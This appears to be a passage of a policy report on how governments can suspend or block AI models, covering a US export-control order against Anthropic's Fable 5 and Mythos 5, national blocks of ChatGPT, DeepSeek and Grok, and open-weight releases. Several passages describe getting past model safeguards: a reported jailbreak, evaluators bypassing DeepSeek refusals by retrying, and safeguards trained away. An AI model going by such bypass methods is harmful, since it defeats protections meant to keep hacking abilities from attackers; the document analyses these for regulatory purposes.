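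In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreign remote access to controlled technology. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, takes this as a sign that legislators thought existing law did not cover such access. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislatures sometimes pass a law only to remove doubt.

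The government's best reply is that customers can use a model's answers to train another model, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, extracted abilities from its models this way. If a foreign company can reproduce much of a model by collecting enough answers, then access might amount to a slow release of the technology.

The Harvard essay answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source from the object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. The comparison supports the critics, although a judge might find distillation a more practical way to copy a product than reverse engineering. Even then, the risk comes from customers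 who send enormous numbers of requests, which would justify limits on bulk use but hardly a ban on uses like the French engineer's spreadsheet.

The weights fit export-control law much better, and giving them to a foreign employee probably counts as a release. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit but notes that a rule limited to weights would not affect ordinary users. It would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign staff, some of whom might be needed to repair the safeguards.

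Anthropic might also have had a defence under section 734.7, which exempts software that has been widely disseminated. This would have been awkward to combine with the main argument, because if customers never receive the model, it is hard to claim that the company has disseminated it to them.

### Whether an answer can be controlled technology

Another theory treats the model's answers as the export, which avoids the problem of release because the answers reach the user. The regulations' definition of "technology" includes information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some cyberattack software is controlled. Rozenshtein suggests that an answer containing such information could therefore be technology.

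This would sensibly separate working attack code from the spreadsheet, but Lutnick's letter made no such distinction. He required a licence for the two models without mentioning particular answers or saying which controlled items they would help to develop. The Harvard essay adds that answers nobody has requested yet are at most a form of potential access, which BIS has said is not a release.

The theory could support an order to stop giving foreign users certain kinds of answers. To justify cutting off all foreign use, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic could not reliably block the dangerous answers while allowing the rest. That depends on how well the classifiers worked, which the company and the government disagreed about from the start.

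### Whether Commerce skipped a required procedure

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), the members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the procedure in section 4817(b)(2)(B). They read it as requiring Commerce to consult other agencies and notify the public before identifying a model as an emerging technology subject to control.

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. He explained that is-informed letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which do review export licence applications (S&P Global, 2026).

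That explanation does not fully answer the members, who had asked how Commerce may identify a new technology to control. Kessler instead compared the letter with the process for granting a licence. The phrase "interim controls" in section 4817(b)(1) gives the government a better argument, because an interim control would be of little use in an emergency if officials had to wait for public comments before imposing it. The members could reply that Congress wanted other agencies to check whether a technology should be controlled at all, and that officials can meet within a day even if they cannot hold a public consultation that quickly.

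Commerce could instead rely on the military-intelligence rule alone, which does not seem to depend on identifying an emerging technology. But that rule applies to a defined group of countries, while the letter also covered users elsewhere, such as a nurse in Canada and the British government. Mayer Brown finds some factual basis for the concern about foreign intelligence services in what is publicly known of the models' hacking abilities, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Under either provision, the department would still have to show that using the model is an export.

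Rozenshtein considered the legal framework plausible on its face, but he wrote before Bloomberg published the letter. Based on the published text, the critics have the stronger case about ordinary users. Courts often defer to the government on national security, though, and a judge who had seen classified evidence might have let the order stand for a few weeks.

### The case for the order and the case against it

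The government acted faster than the statutory procedures in Europe or those proposed in the US would normally allow, and it got a result within three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) quotes a Commerce spokesman who presented the two weeks of work leading up to the partial return as a success.

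Officials also had some reason for caution. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts, and only safeguards block those abilities in Fable 5. When somebody gets past one safeguard, nobody knows at first how much else the same method will unlock. This is a good argument for a suspension of a few days while specialists find out, but a weaker explanation for why Fable 5 was still offline on 29 June.

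Kessler denied that the department had simply acted on a complaint from Amazon. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the committee, adding that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce body that tests such models. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers had a high opinion of the safeguards whose weakness led to the shutdown. Strong safeguards can still have a gap, but the public cannot judge how serious this one was without CAISI's report.

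The critics' most serious factual claim is that other models could do the same things. Anthropic says Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the flaws that Fable 5 had found in Amazon's report. At least eight other models, including one of Anthropic's smaller ones, produced the same demonstration in the one case where Fable 5 had shown how to exploit a flaw. A foreign intelligence service that lost Fable 5 could have switched to any of them.

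The company ran these tests itself and had every reason to play down the problem. But the government could easily check them, and the members of Congress asked Commerce for the results of any tests of other models against the same standard. Those results would show whether officials had found something unique to Fable 5 or had acted against it only because somebody reported it. The second possibility is particularly worrying because the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over the company's exclusion from Pentagon contracts.

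Nobody outside the government could tell what standard the order applied. The Commerce Department had published no criteria, and the letter to Anthropic gave no details of the danger. Anthropic says that officials provided evidence only verbally and that it had to work out which report had prompted the order. The company had no hearing before the models went offline. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* notes that nothing about the episode appeared in the Federal Register. Other developers could not tell from news coverage which flaws in their own safeguards would lead to a similar order.

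The administration's policy made the export-control order even harder to predict. Trump's executive order of 2 June had created a voluntary testing scheme and disclaimed any mandatory licence for releasing models. The R Street Institute argues that the Commerce Department imposed such a licence ten days later, with less process than the voluntary scheme offered. Supporters of the export-control order could say that an export licence is different from a release licence, but the distinction made little practical difference for a service with customers worldwide.

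### The conditions of return

Lutnick set the conditions for lifting the controls after negotiating with Anthropic, without the involvement of Congress or a court. The company learned what would satisfy the department mostly through private talks. Lutnick's three letters changed the rules as follows.

| Letter | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Powers Lutnick kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Licence needed for every foreign person | Licence needed for every foreign person | To keep the requirement until further notice |
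| 26 June | No licence for listed organisations, their foreign employees or Anthropic's own | No change | To change the list at any time |
| 30 June | No licence | No licence | To reimpose the licence if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments |

Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes Lutnick's finding of 26 June that "appropriate safeguards" were in place for the listed organisations. He did not describe the safeguards, and critics asked how he had chosen the organisations. A company left off the list had no published test to meet and no obvious way to appeal, even if it defended equally important systems.

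According to Semafor, officials were also concerned that Anthropic had released Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. The concern was reportedly about a South Korean telecoms company. If so, removing that company from Project Glasswing would have addressed it without taking Fable 5 from the public. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions a different worry, that a China-linked group might reach Mythos through the gap in Fable 5's safeguards, but notes that this rests on anonymous sources.

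To have its models fully restored, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026). The promise about future models goes well beyond the flaw that started the dispute. It also gives Lutnick a ground for reimposing the licence without any particular danger, since he could decide that Anthropic was not cooperating diligently enough.

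Anthropic's public commitments were more specific. It offered designated agencies earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials could test both before broad release. It also promised to tell the government quickly about significant ways around its safeguards, to provide computing power and staff for joint research, and to help develop a voluntary industry standard.

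As part of that work, Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are methods of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's proposal rates a jailbreak on four measures: how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack still requires, and how easily others could learn the method. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon report is accurate, the technique would score low on at least the first two. A regulator could use such a scale to explain its decisions, but should not let the companies alone decide what score calls for a suspension.

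Anthropic warned that the new classifier would block more harmless requests during routine programming, so customers got back a slightly less useful model. Access to Mythos 5 also stayed limited for a time. After the licence requirement ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on which other partners could have it.

### Lawsuits, requests and rules since June

Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June, before the controls ended, because its Canadian developers had lost access to the model they worked with. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion described the harm as "existential" and wanted the judge to cancel the order. The company argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the 2018 Act and other laws.

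The government withdrew the order a week later, which left the judge with little to cancel. No court appears to have ruled on it by early December. Anthropic did not join the suit, and its own case over the Pentagon's decision concerns different laws. That case was still pending in November, according to Krumins and Ligon (2026) in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Any order that lasts only a few weeks is likely to end before a court can review it, so whether hosted access is an export may stay unresolved until Commerce issues another such order.

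The letter influenced other companies without any further order. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said the process was not "optimal". Voluntary testing is also much less voluntary once companies have seen what may happen if they decline. In July, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer volunteer for testing, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

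No second letter of this kind to a model developer appears to have become public by early December. This is only weak evidence that none was sent, because BIS sends such letters in confidence. The Fable 5 order became public because Anthropic announced it and hundreds of millions of people could see that the model was gone. A small company with a few business customers might comply without the public noticing.

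In November BIS issued a public rule on remote access to computing power, not to models. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence if they know advanced chips will go to a data centre providing more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, and BIS gave the public 60 days to comment. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) notes that data centres already serving such companies have 90 days to obtain licences.

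The new rule does not settle the dispute over Fable 5, because it attaches conditions to the use of chips, which are physically shipped, and a hosted model is not. The rule does show that BIS can write controls on remote access with a published threshold and a defined group of countries. It also lets BIS add requirements by is-informed letter, so companies will still face some private orders in addition to the public rule.

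### What a regulator can take from the case

Anthropic disagreed with the order but complied in under seven hours. Officials can stop a hosted model that quickly if they know whom to contact and the company obeys.

Most of the people the order harmed had nothing to do with the flaw. Security teams lost a tool for repairing software. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models and one of the few organisations able to judge the danger independently, lost access in the middle of an evaluation. At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could cut off access overnight, it would harm both the economies that depend on American AI and the companies that sell it. Some European legislators called for European alternatives. If allied governments buy or build their own models for this reason, future American orders will not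 cover those models.

A statute could prevent much of this. It should give the regulator direct power over access to a hosted model, whatever the user's nationality, so that judges would not have to decide whether a conversation is an export. Officials could then target the dangerous function. In this case, they might have ordered Anthropic to block the reported technique within 48 hours and suspended Fable 5 only if the company failed to do so, while approved defenders and government testers kept their access.

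The regulator should also have to give the company its evidence with the order, even if some of it stays secret from the public. Anthropic spent part of the crisis guessing what the government had seen, which must have delayed the repair. The FRONTIER Act would require a written finding and conditions for lifting a final order, but it would not require officials to check whether other available models have the same ability. That check would be worth adding, because if five models can do the same harm, suspending one protects almost nobody. The regulator should either act against all five or explain why one is different.

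## Blocking a service through app stores, networks and suppliers

The order against Fable 5 worked because Anthropic is an American company and obeyed it. A provider abroad may have no staff or property that the authority can reach, and may refuse to obey. The authority can then turn to the companies that connect the provider to its users, such as app stores, internet providers, cloud companies and payment firms. It can also stop public bodies from using the service.

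Suppose Developer C, a foreign company, ignores a request to withdraw a hosted model that can break into hospital networks. No government appears to have blocked a foreign model for that kind of danger, but regulators in four countries have restricted chatbots under privacy or content laws.

### Three chatbots in four countries

| Service and country | Start | Legal basis | What stopped | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
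| ChatGPT, Italy | 30 March 2023 | EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 58(2)(f) | The whole service | 28 April 2023, after OpenAI made changes |
| DeepSeek, Italy | 30 January 2025 | The same article | Lawful use of Italian users' data; the app had already left the stores | Still in force in January 2026 |
| DeepSeek, South Korea | 15 February 2025 | Personal Information Protection Act, through a recommendation that DeepSeek accepted | New downloads of the app | 28 April 2025, after DeepSeek made changes |
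| Grok, Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020 | Access to Grok | About 1 February 2026, on conditions |
| Grok, Malaysia | 11 January 2026 | Content law, including section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act | Access to Grok | 23 January 2026, after X confirmed new safeguards |

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. According to its final decision on ChatGPT, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the chatbot gave false information about people and had no age check. The authority's president ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, which in effect closed the service there, because a chatbot cannot answer a message without processing it. He used an emergency procedure, and the board ratified the order on 8 April, according to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*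 (2023).

OpenAI blocked Italian users itself and offered to cooperate, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body. Internet providers did not have to do anything. In the press release *ChatGPT*, the regulator, Garante Privacy, promised to suspend the order if OpenAI made a set of changes by 30 April. The service returned two days before the deadline.

The same legal power achieved much less against DeepSeek, a Chinese company. The Garante sent it questions on 28 January 2025. DeepSeek replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market, had removed its app from Italian app stores, and was not subject to EU law. Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) records that officials checked and found the website still open and existing users still able to log in. The Garante ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data as soon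 as it received the order, or face fines and criminal penalties. But the order was addressed only to two companies in China and gave no instructions to Italian internet providers.

South Korea's privacy regulator recommended that DeepSeek suspend its service while fixing its faults, and DeepSeek agreed, according to Fortune (2025). Inspectors then found that DeepSeek had sent the text of users' prompts to Volcano, a Chinese firm. If DeepSeek accepted the regulator's recommendations within ten days, they would count as an official correction order, according to Radio Free Asia's *China’s DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025). The app came back after 72 days, although the company had accepted the recommendations only in part, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

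*DeepSeek One Year Later*, a legal study from January 2026, suggests why the company treated the two countries differently. The Korean regulator had imposed severe penalties before, including an order to destroy AI models trained on unlawfully obtained data. Korea also demanded a local representative, and may have been a more important market for DeepSeek than any one European country. The study adds that DeepSeek reportedly had fewer than 200 employees and faced a dozen regulators at once, so it may have been overwhelmed as well as unwilling to comply.

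The Grok cases concerned sexual images of real people, including children, that users of Elon Musk's chatbot had made without consent. Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI, the companies behind Grok, on 3 and 8 January 2026, and restricted access to the chatbot on 11 January (Bernama, 2026). The Star's *No Grok for now, says MCMC* (2026) reported that the regulator had found the companies' answers insufficient and called the block "preventive and proportionate" while legal proceedings continued. The regulator lifted the restriction twelve days later, after X's representatives gave commitments at a meeting (Bernama, *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok*, 2026).

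Indonesia had blocked Grok a day before Malaysia. Antara, the national news agency, reports that the ministry wanted to protect women, children and the public from the harm such images do. The ministry relied on a 2020 regulation on private operators of electronic systems, according to VOI's *Komdigi Officially Breaks Access to Grok AI*. X sent the minister a letter listing the steps it had taken against misuse, and the ministry began to restore access about three weeks after the block. VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law* quotes an official who said the restoration was conditional and could be reviewed at any time.

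In four of the five cases, the block ended because the provider wanted its users back. The block worked as a bargaining tool and did not need to keep out every user. Developer C might respond the same way if it had many customers in the country, but if it had few, it could behave as DeepSeek did in Italy.

### App stores

An order to remove an app goes to Apple and Google, which run the main stores and can take it down within hours without the provider's help. New users can no longer download it from those stores, but people who already have the app can normally keep using it, as they did in South Korea. The website also stays open. People can still get the app by using a store account registered in another country or, on an Android phone, by installing it from somewhere else.

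Non-binding requests can fail to get an app removed from stores. In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app from German stores or bring it into line with EU law. DeepSeek did neither, so in June she sent Apple and Google formal notices under Article 16 of the EU's Digital Services Act that the app was illegal content. The notices did not bind the two companies, and *DeepSeek One Year Later* reports that the app was still in their German stores in January 2026. The study also questions whether a private company should have to judge a complicated privacy dispute, and whether the commissioner relied on the right part of the law. An app store would find it even harder to judge whether Model C was dangerous.

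A statute can let a regulator decide which apps to block and require app stores to comply. The 2024 US law on TikTok forbids app stores and hosting companies from distributing certain apps controlled by foreign adversaries. The penalty is up to $5,000 for each American user, so a store that ignored the ban and served a million people could owe $5 billion. In China, Apple removed chatbot apps shortly before rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, after telling the developers that they needed a permit.

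Removing an app from app stores is a good way to protect the public from a chatbot people use on their phones. It would do little about Model C, because somebody who breaks into hospital networks is more likely to connect a hacking tool to the model through its API, which does not involve an app store.

### Internet providers

An order for a network block goes to the country's internet providers and covers the service's website as well as its app. The simplest kind of block uses the domain name system (DNS), which turns a website's name into the numerical address of a server. The provider removes the website's entry from its DNS records, so its customers' devices cannot find the server. Providers can set this up within minutes of receiving the order, but customers can get round it by choosing a different DNS service in their settings.

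Internet providers can also refuse to carry traffic to the server's numerical address. This is harder to avoid, but unrelated websites often share an address, so the block may cut off access to them too. Neither method stops someone using a virtual private network (VPN), which sends the user's traffic through an encrypted connection to a computer in another country, so the internet provider sees only the connection to that computer.

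In January 2026, eWeek's *Grok AI Still Operational in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* reported that people in Indonesia and Malaysia could still use Grok by changing their DNS settings or using a VPN. That suggests the block relied at least partly on DNS, the directory that matches site names to addresses. Grok was also harder to block than most chatbots because people used it inside X. A government that blocks only the chatbot's own address leaves that route open, while blocking all of X would cut off a great deal of lawful speech.

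Other companies' products create a more serious gap. If a foreign software firm builds Model C into its own service, its servers contact Developer C's servers abroad, and no internet provider in the blocking country sees the connection. Officials would have to find and block each such product separately, or order domestic businesses not to use Model C in any form. A register that customers must check, as Hadfield and her co-authors propose, would help with businesses that obey the law.

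China has an explicit power to block foreign AI services. Under Article 20 of its Interim Measures, when a generative AI service from outside mainland China breaks Chinese law, the Cyberspace Administration notifies the relevant bodies to take technical and other necessary measures against it. The regulator does not have to show an imminent danger, so a service's failure to file could be enough. The regulator does not appear to have announced using Article 20 against a named service. Its effect would be hard to test, because China's network filters already covered many foreign websites before 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models there.

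### Cloud companies and payment firms

None of the five blocks involved a cloud company or a payment firm. But if a provider refuses to obey, an order to the company that runs its servers is potentially the strongest measure, because it can stop the service for users in every country at once. The government needs authority over that company. The United States has authority over Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but most countries have none over any large cloud company. If Developer C uses its own data centre in its home country, there is no cloud company to order.

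The cloud company can cut off an account in minutes. How long the provider then stays offline depends mainly on how quickly it can find other chips. If Model C has 400 billion parameters and each takes two bytes, its weights fill 800 gigabytes, which Developer C could copy in about 11 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. A chip such as the H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so ten would hold the weights, and two machines with eight chips each would leave enough memory to run the model. At $2 per chip-hour, the two machines would cost less than $800 a day. Serving millions of customers takes thousands of chips, and Developer C might need weeks or months to find them elsewhere. But it could keep serving a few customers who paid well, and these might include the ones officials most wanted to stop.

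If Developer C keeps other products on the same account, the cut-off could also harm people who have nothing to do with Model C. The order should therefore name the model and its servers, and let the cloud company leave the rest of the account running.

A government can order banks and card networks to stop processing a provider's subscriptions. The effect builds slowly because subscribers have often already paid for the month or the year, and they can switch to a foreign card, cryptocurrency or a reseller. A provider that depends on subscriptions would lose income, but DeepSeek's chatbot is free, so its ordinary users would not have noticed. Payment cut-offs suit a long dispute with a commercial provider better than an emergency.

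### Public purchasing and the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A government can stop its own staff from using a model faster than it can stop anybody else. Many governments blocked DeepSeek for their staff. In Canada, the government's chief information officer recommended on 7 February 2025 that departments restrict the chatbot, and the agency that manages computer systems for 43 of them immediately blocked it on the mobile devices under its control. The government's own technicians could do this without DeepSeek's cooperation. Staff could still use the chatbot on their own phones, and the public was not affected.

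The Pentagon used a harsher form of exclusion in early 2026, when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code. That section lets the department keep a supplier out of contracts for national-security systems when an adversary might sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Officials must first find that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Rozenshtein called the attempt "legally dubious" in June, and Judge Lin ruled against it on constitutional grounds in August, but litigation was still pending in November.

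Even a lawful designation would be a poor way to deal with a dangerous model. The statute's test is whether somebody might use a supplier to harm the government's systems. A loyal company whose model helps criminals does not meet that test, however dangerous the model is. Excluding the company would also still let it sell to the public, including criminals, while military security teams would lose a tool they could use for defence.

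An exclusion meant as a safety measure should end when the company has fixed the danger. But Rozenshtein notes that after the export-control order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated having kicked Anthropic "out of our building—forever". Officials who want to keep a dangerous model out of government systems could suspend its use and state what would have to change, without making any claim about the supplier's loyalty.

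Powers aimed at supplier risk fit foreign developers somewhat better. Several governments restricted DeepSeek partly because they feared that Chinese intelligence services could access officials' data. That is a supplier risk, but it has little to do with whether the model could attack a hospital.

### What carries over from privacy and content law

Data protection law gives a regulator no ground for acting on a model's hacking ability. Officials could probably use some privacy fault in Model C as a pretext, but Developer C could then end the block by correcting the fault. DeepSeek returned to the Korean stores with a privacy policy in Korean, an age check and a way for users to keep their prompts out of training, none of which changed what the model could do. A law on harmful content is closer to what a regulator needs, because Indonesia and Malaysia made X change what Grok would produce.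 But working attack code is not obscene, so a statute would have to name it as a ground for blocking.

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, issued an order against DeepSeek two days after first questioning the company. Malaysia blocked a service eight days after its first notice. Both kept investigating or negotiating after the services had become unlawful or unavailable. A law on dangerous models could allow a similar provisional block, with a time limit and written conditions for lifting it.

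Greece's data protection authority got the quickest result from DeepSeek in Europe. On 21 May 2025 it ordered the company to appoint a representative in the EU, and DeepSeek did so on 28 May. Other regulators had been pointing out for months that it had none. *DeepSeek One Year Later* infers that enforcing simple duties, where it is clear whether a company has complied, may get faster results than broad investigations. A model register could require companies to appoint a representative before they release a model.

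The protection that a national block gives carries over least well to Model C. When Italy stops DeepSeek from processing Italians' data, it protects the service's own users, who are in Italy. A national block protects less fully against sexual deepfakes, since somebody in another country can still make an image of a Malaysian woman. An Italian block on Model C would give hardly any protection, because a criminal can attack a hospital in Italy from anywhere, and the block does not apply in most places.

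### Ordinary users and determined attackers

There are few good measurements of what happens after a block. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries before and after Italy's ChatGPT block. Italian programmers' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Data on Google searches and on Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, suggested that the use of tools for getting round blocks rose significantly. The study suggests that people who need a tool for work adapt within days, but it does not show how many programmers regained access to ChatGPT, because some may have gone back to their old methods.

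The best-known figure for DeepSeek is a 960% rise in downloads in the nine months after it released its R1 model in January 2025. CAISI counted these on Hugging Face, where people download the model's weights, so the figure doesn't show whether Italians stopped using the chatbot. *DeepSeek One Year Later* credits regulation with keeping the company's market share low in the West. That may be right, but Western users also had ChatGPT and other familiar chatbots, and the app stayed in the German stores throughout. DeepSeek can withstand the loss of Italy because it has users elsewhere. The same study cites Microsoft's estimates that it had 43% of the market in Russia and 56% in Belarus.

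Most people do not go to much trouble to reach a blocked chatbot when a similar one is easily available. A block that some users can get around is therefore still worth having for harms that grow with the number of users, such as careless handling of personal data. If a block stops 95% of a service's users in a country, it probably prevents roughly 95% of that harm there.

One person is enough to attack a hospital. Suppose ten of the million users want to do so, and each has a 30% chance of getting round the block. If they act independently, the chance that at least one gets round it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Each person's real chance is surely higher than 30%, since anyone able to direct an attack on a hospital network can install a VPN.

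The block would still deter some opportunists, and it would put pressure on Developer C if the company valued its customers in the country. Officials should not count on more than that. While the block is in place, they would need to warn hospitals, help them repair their software, and persuade the government of Developer C's home country to act, because that government may be the only one that can order the servers switched off.

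## Stopping models whose weights can be downloaded

Developer C's home government could stop Model C by ordering the servers switched off, but that would not work for an open-weight model. Suppose Developer D publishes the weights of Model D, which has 400 billion parameters, and three weeks later outside testers find that it can break into hospital networks. By then thousands of people may have downloaded the weights, and their copies will keep working even if Developer D closes down.

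*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains that a developer that publishes weights can no longer watch for misuse, ban users or repair weak safeguards. Others can also train the safeguards away. AISI's testers didn't need to do this with DeepSeek V4-Pro, because they could get past its occasional refusals of hacking tasks by trying again a few times. Users can also weaken safeguards by accident. *Beyond the binary*, by the Centre for Future Generations, cites research in which seemingly harmless further training weakened safeguards and standard tests often missed the change.

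Derivatives also multiply quickly. About a week after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the head of Hugging Face, Clem Delangue, counted more than 500 derivatives on the site. They had 2.5 million downloads in total, about five times as many as the original. Downloads overstate the number of users, since one company's software may fetch the same files repeatedly. Even so, an order that named only R1 would have missed most of the copies in circulation.

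A developer can do little to stop people from copying a model once its weights have spread, as Meta found in 2023. In February, it offered the weights of the original LLaMA, a large language model, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a file-sharing network, where each downloader's computer passes pieces of the files to others. Meta knew whom it had approved, had forbidden them to share the files, and sent takedown notices to websites, but people kept copying the model. By mid-March, a programmer had written software that ran the smallest version on a laptop, and Stanford researchers had made a derivative of it for less than $600. A government could have threatened heavier penalties than Meta, but it would have had the same difficulty because a file-sharing network has no operator to receive an order.

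### Before release

Officials have four main options before Developer D publishes anything: testing, delay, staged access and a ban.

A model with downloadable weights needs more demanding tests than a hosted one. Somebody will soon remove the safeguards, so testers need to measure what Model D can do without them, and measure again after training it further on attack code. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reported in August 2026 that the American testing scheme, a set of voluntary White House reviews, did not appear to cover open models.

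If testers find a dangerous ability, the developer can try to remove it. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) finds that filtering harmful material out of the training data shows promise, particularly against complex abilities such as helping to develop weapons. Hacking ability is harder to filter out, because legitimate customers want a model that programs well. Even so, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (Ding and Anderson) reports that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November 2026, and that Moonshot AI did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Someone with the weights may be able to restore part of what a developer removed.

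A delay gives defenders time to prepare. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, carried out security reviews and warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Developer D could go further and offer Model D to security firms as a hosted service for three months, so that they could repair hospital software before the weights came out. Giving selected organisations the weights themselves is riskier, because one leak can make them public, as happened with LLaMA. The Centre for Future Generations proposes staged access as the general rule. Developers would widen access to a model only as they showed that it was safe.

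A developer can also decide not to publish, as Alibaba did with the latest flagship model in its Qwen series. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that safety reviews will achieve little unless governments ban the models that fail them. It quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers, while criminals abroad would still download the files. This objection is strong against a ban on using a foreign model that is already online, but much weaker against a ban on a domestic developer publishing a new one, because nobody else has the files yet.

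China may soon control the publication of model weights more tightly than any other country. On 16 October 2026 it proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export control list. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), the criteria for controlled models include training compute of 10²⁶ FLOP, two trillion parameters and a place in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs. The American order against Fable 5 did nearly the opposite by cutting off a hosted service.

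The Chinese ministries also required exporters to start registering immediately, before the list is final. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) found no precedent for this in earlier revisions and suggests that officials want better data before they decide what to license. The activities that require registration include licensing listed technology abroad. This might cover an open-weight release, which offers a licence to everyone in the world, but the draft does not make clear what counts as exporting a model.

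The American bills are poorly suited to open-weight models. The FRONTIER Act requires an imminent catastrophic risk, which is hard to show while Model D is still on its developer's machines. Once the weights are public, the risk may well be imminent, but an order can no longer remove it. A statute should let officials delay the publication of weights if they have evidence of a dangerous ability, without also having to show that anybody is about to misuse it.

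### Orders to the developer and to hosting sites

If testers find the danger on the day of release, officials must act quickly, because anyone with a one-gigabit-a-second connection can download Model D's 800 gigabytes of weights in less than two hours. Officials can order Developer D to take down the files, stop releasing updates and publish a warning. They also need to contact the sites that host copies, especially Hugging Face.

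Hugging Face's terms forbid unlawful content and let the company restrict or remove models. In 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model that a YouTuber had trained on posts from an abusive forum, but users who already had the files kept them. Model D would be harder to judge, because a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking may break neither the law nor the site's rules. In the EU, a hosting company can become liable if it knows that it is storing illegal content and does not act quickly. This rule covers only content that is already illegal, so a statute should make it illegal to host a model that is under a suspension order.

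A site can find exact copies of a model by computing a short code, called a hash, from each file and can then remove every file whose hash matches the original's. The hash no longer matches if somebody changes a single weight, and many people compress models to run on cheaper machines, which changes nearly all the weights. Hugging Face also lets users state which model theirs is based on, so officials could find the derivatives whose makers had filled in that field honestly, but somebody trying to evade the order would leave it blank.

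A thorough takedown would still stop most casual users from getting Model D and stop companies from renting it out through the site. It would not bind ModelScope, a similar site that Alibaba runs in China, or affect file-sharing networks.

### After the files have spread

It is unclear how far the EU's power to recall a model covers copies that people have already downloaded, because the AI Act defines recall only for AI systems, which are products that companies build around models. Recall means any measure that aims to get a system back from the organisations using it, take it out of service or disable it. If the European Commission applied that definition to Model D, Developer D would have to try to end the model's use, for example by asking known users to delete their copies. The developer could not force them to do so, and it may not be able to withdraw their legal permission to use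 the model, because some common open licences, such as Apache 2.0, are irrevocable.

The Commission's request would bind only the provider, and a court would probably not let the Commission fine Developer D for failing to retrieve copies that other people had downloaded. National authorities could separately order companies to withdraw risky products that use Model D, but people running the model at home would receive no order. The EU could therefore remove Model D from much of the legal market but not from private computers.

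Warnings can reach some people whom an order cannot. If Developer D required an email address before each download, it could warn everyone who downloaded the model directly, but not people who got the files from somebody else. Businesses need to know when a product they bought contains Model D, and they could find out from a register that records each product's underlying model. Warnings help honest users and potential victims, but they don't stop criminals and might confirm to them that the model works.

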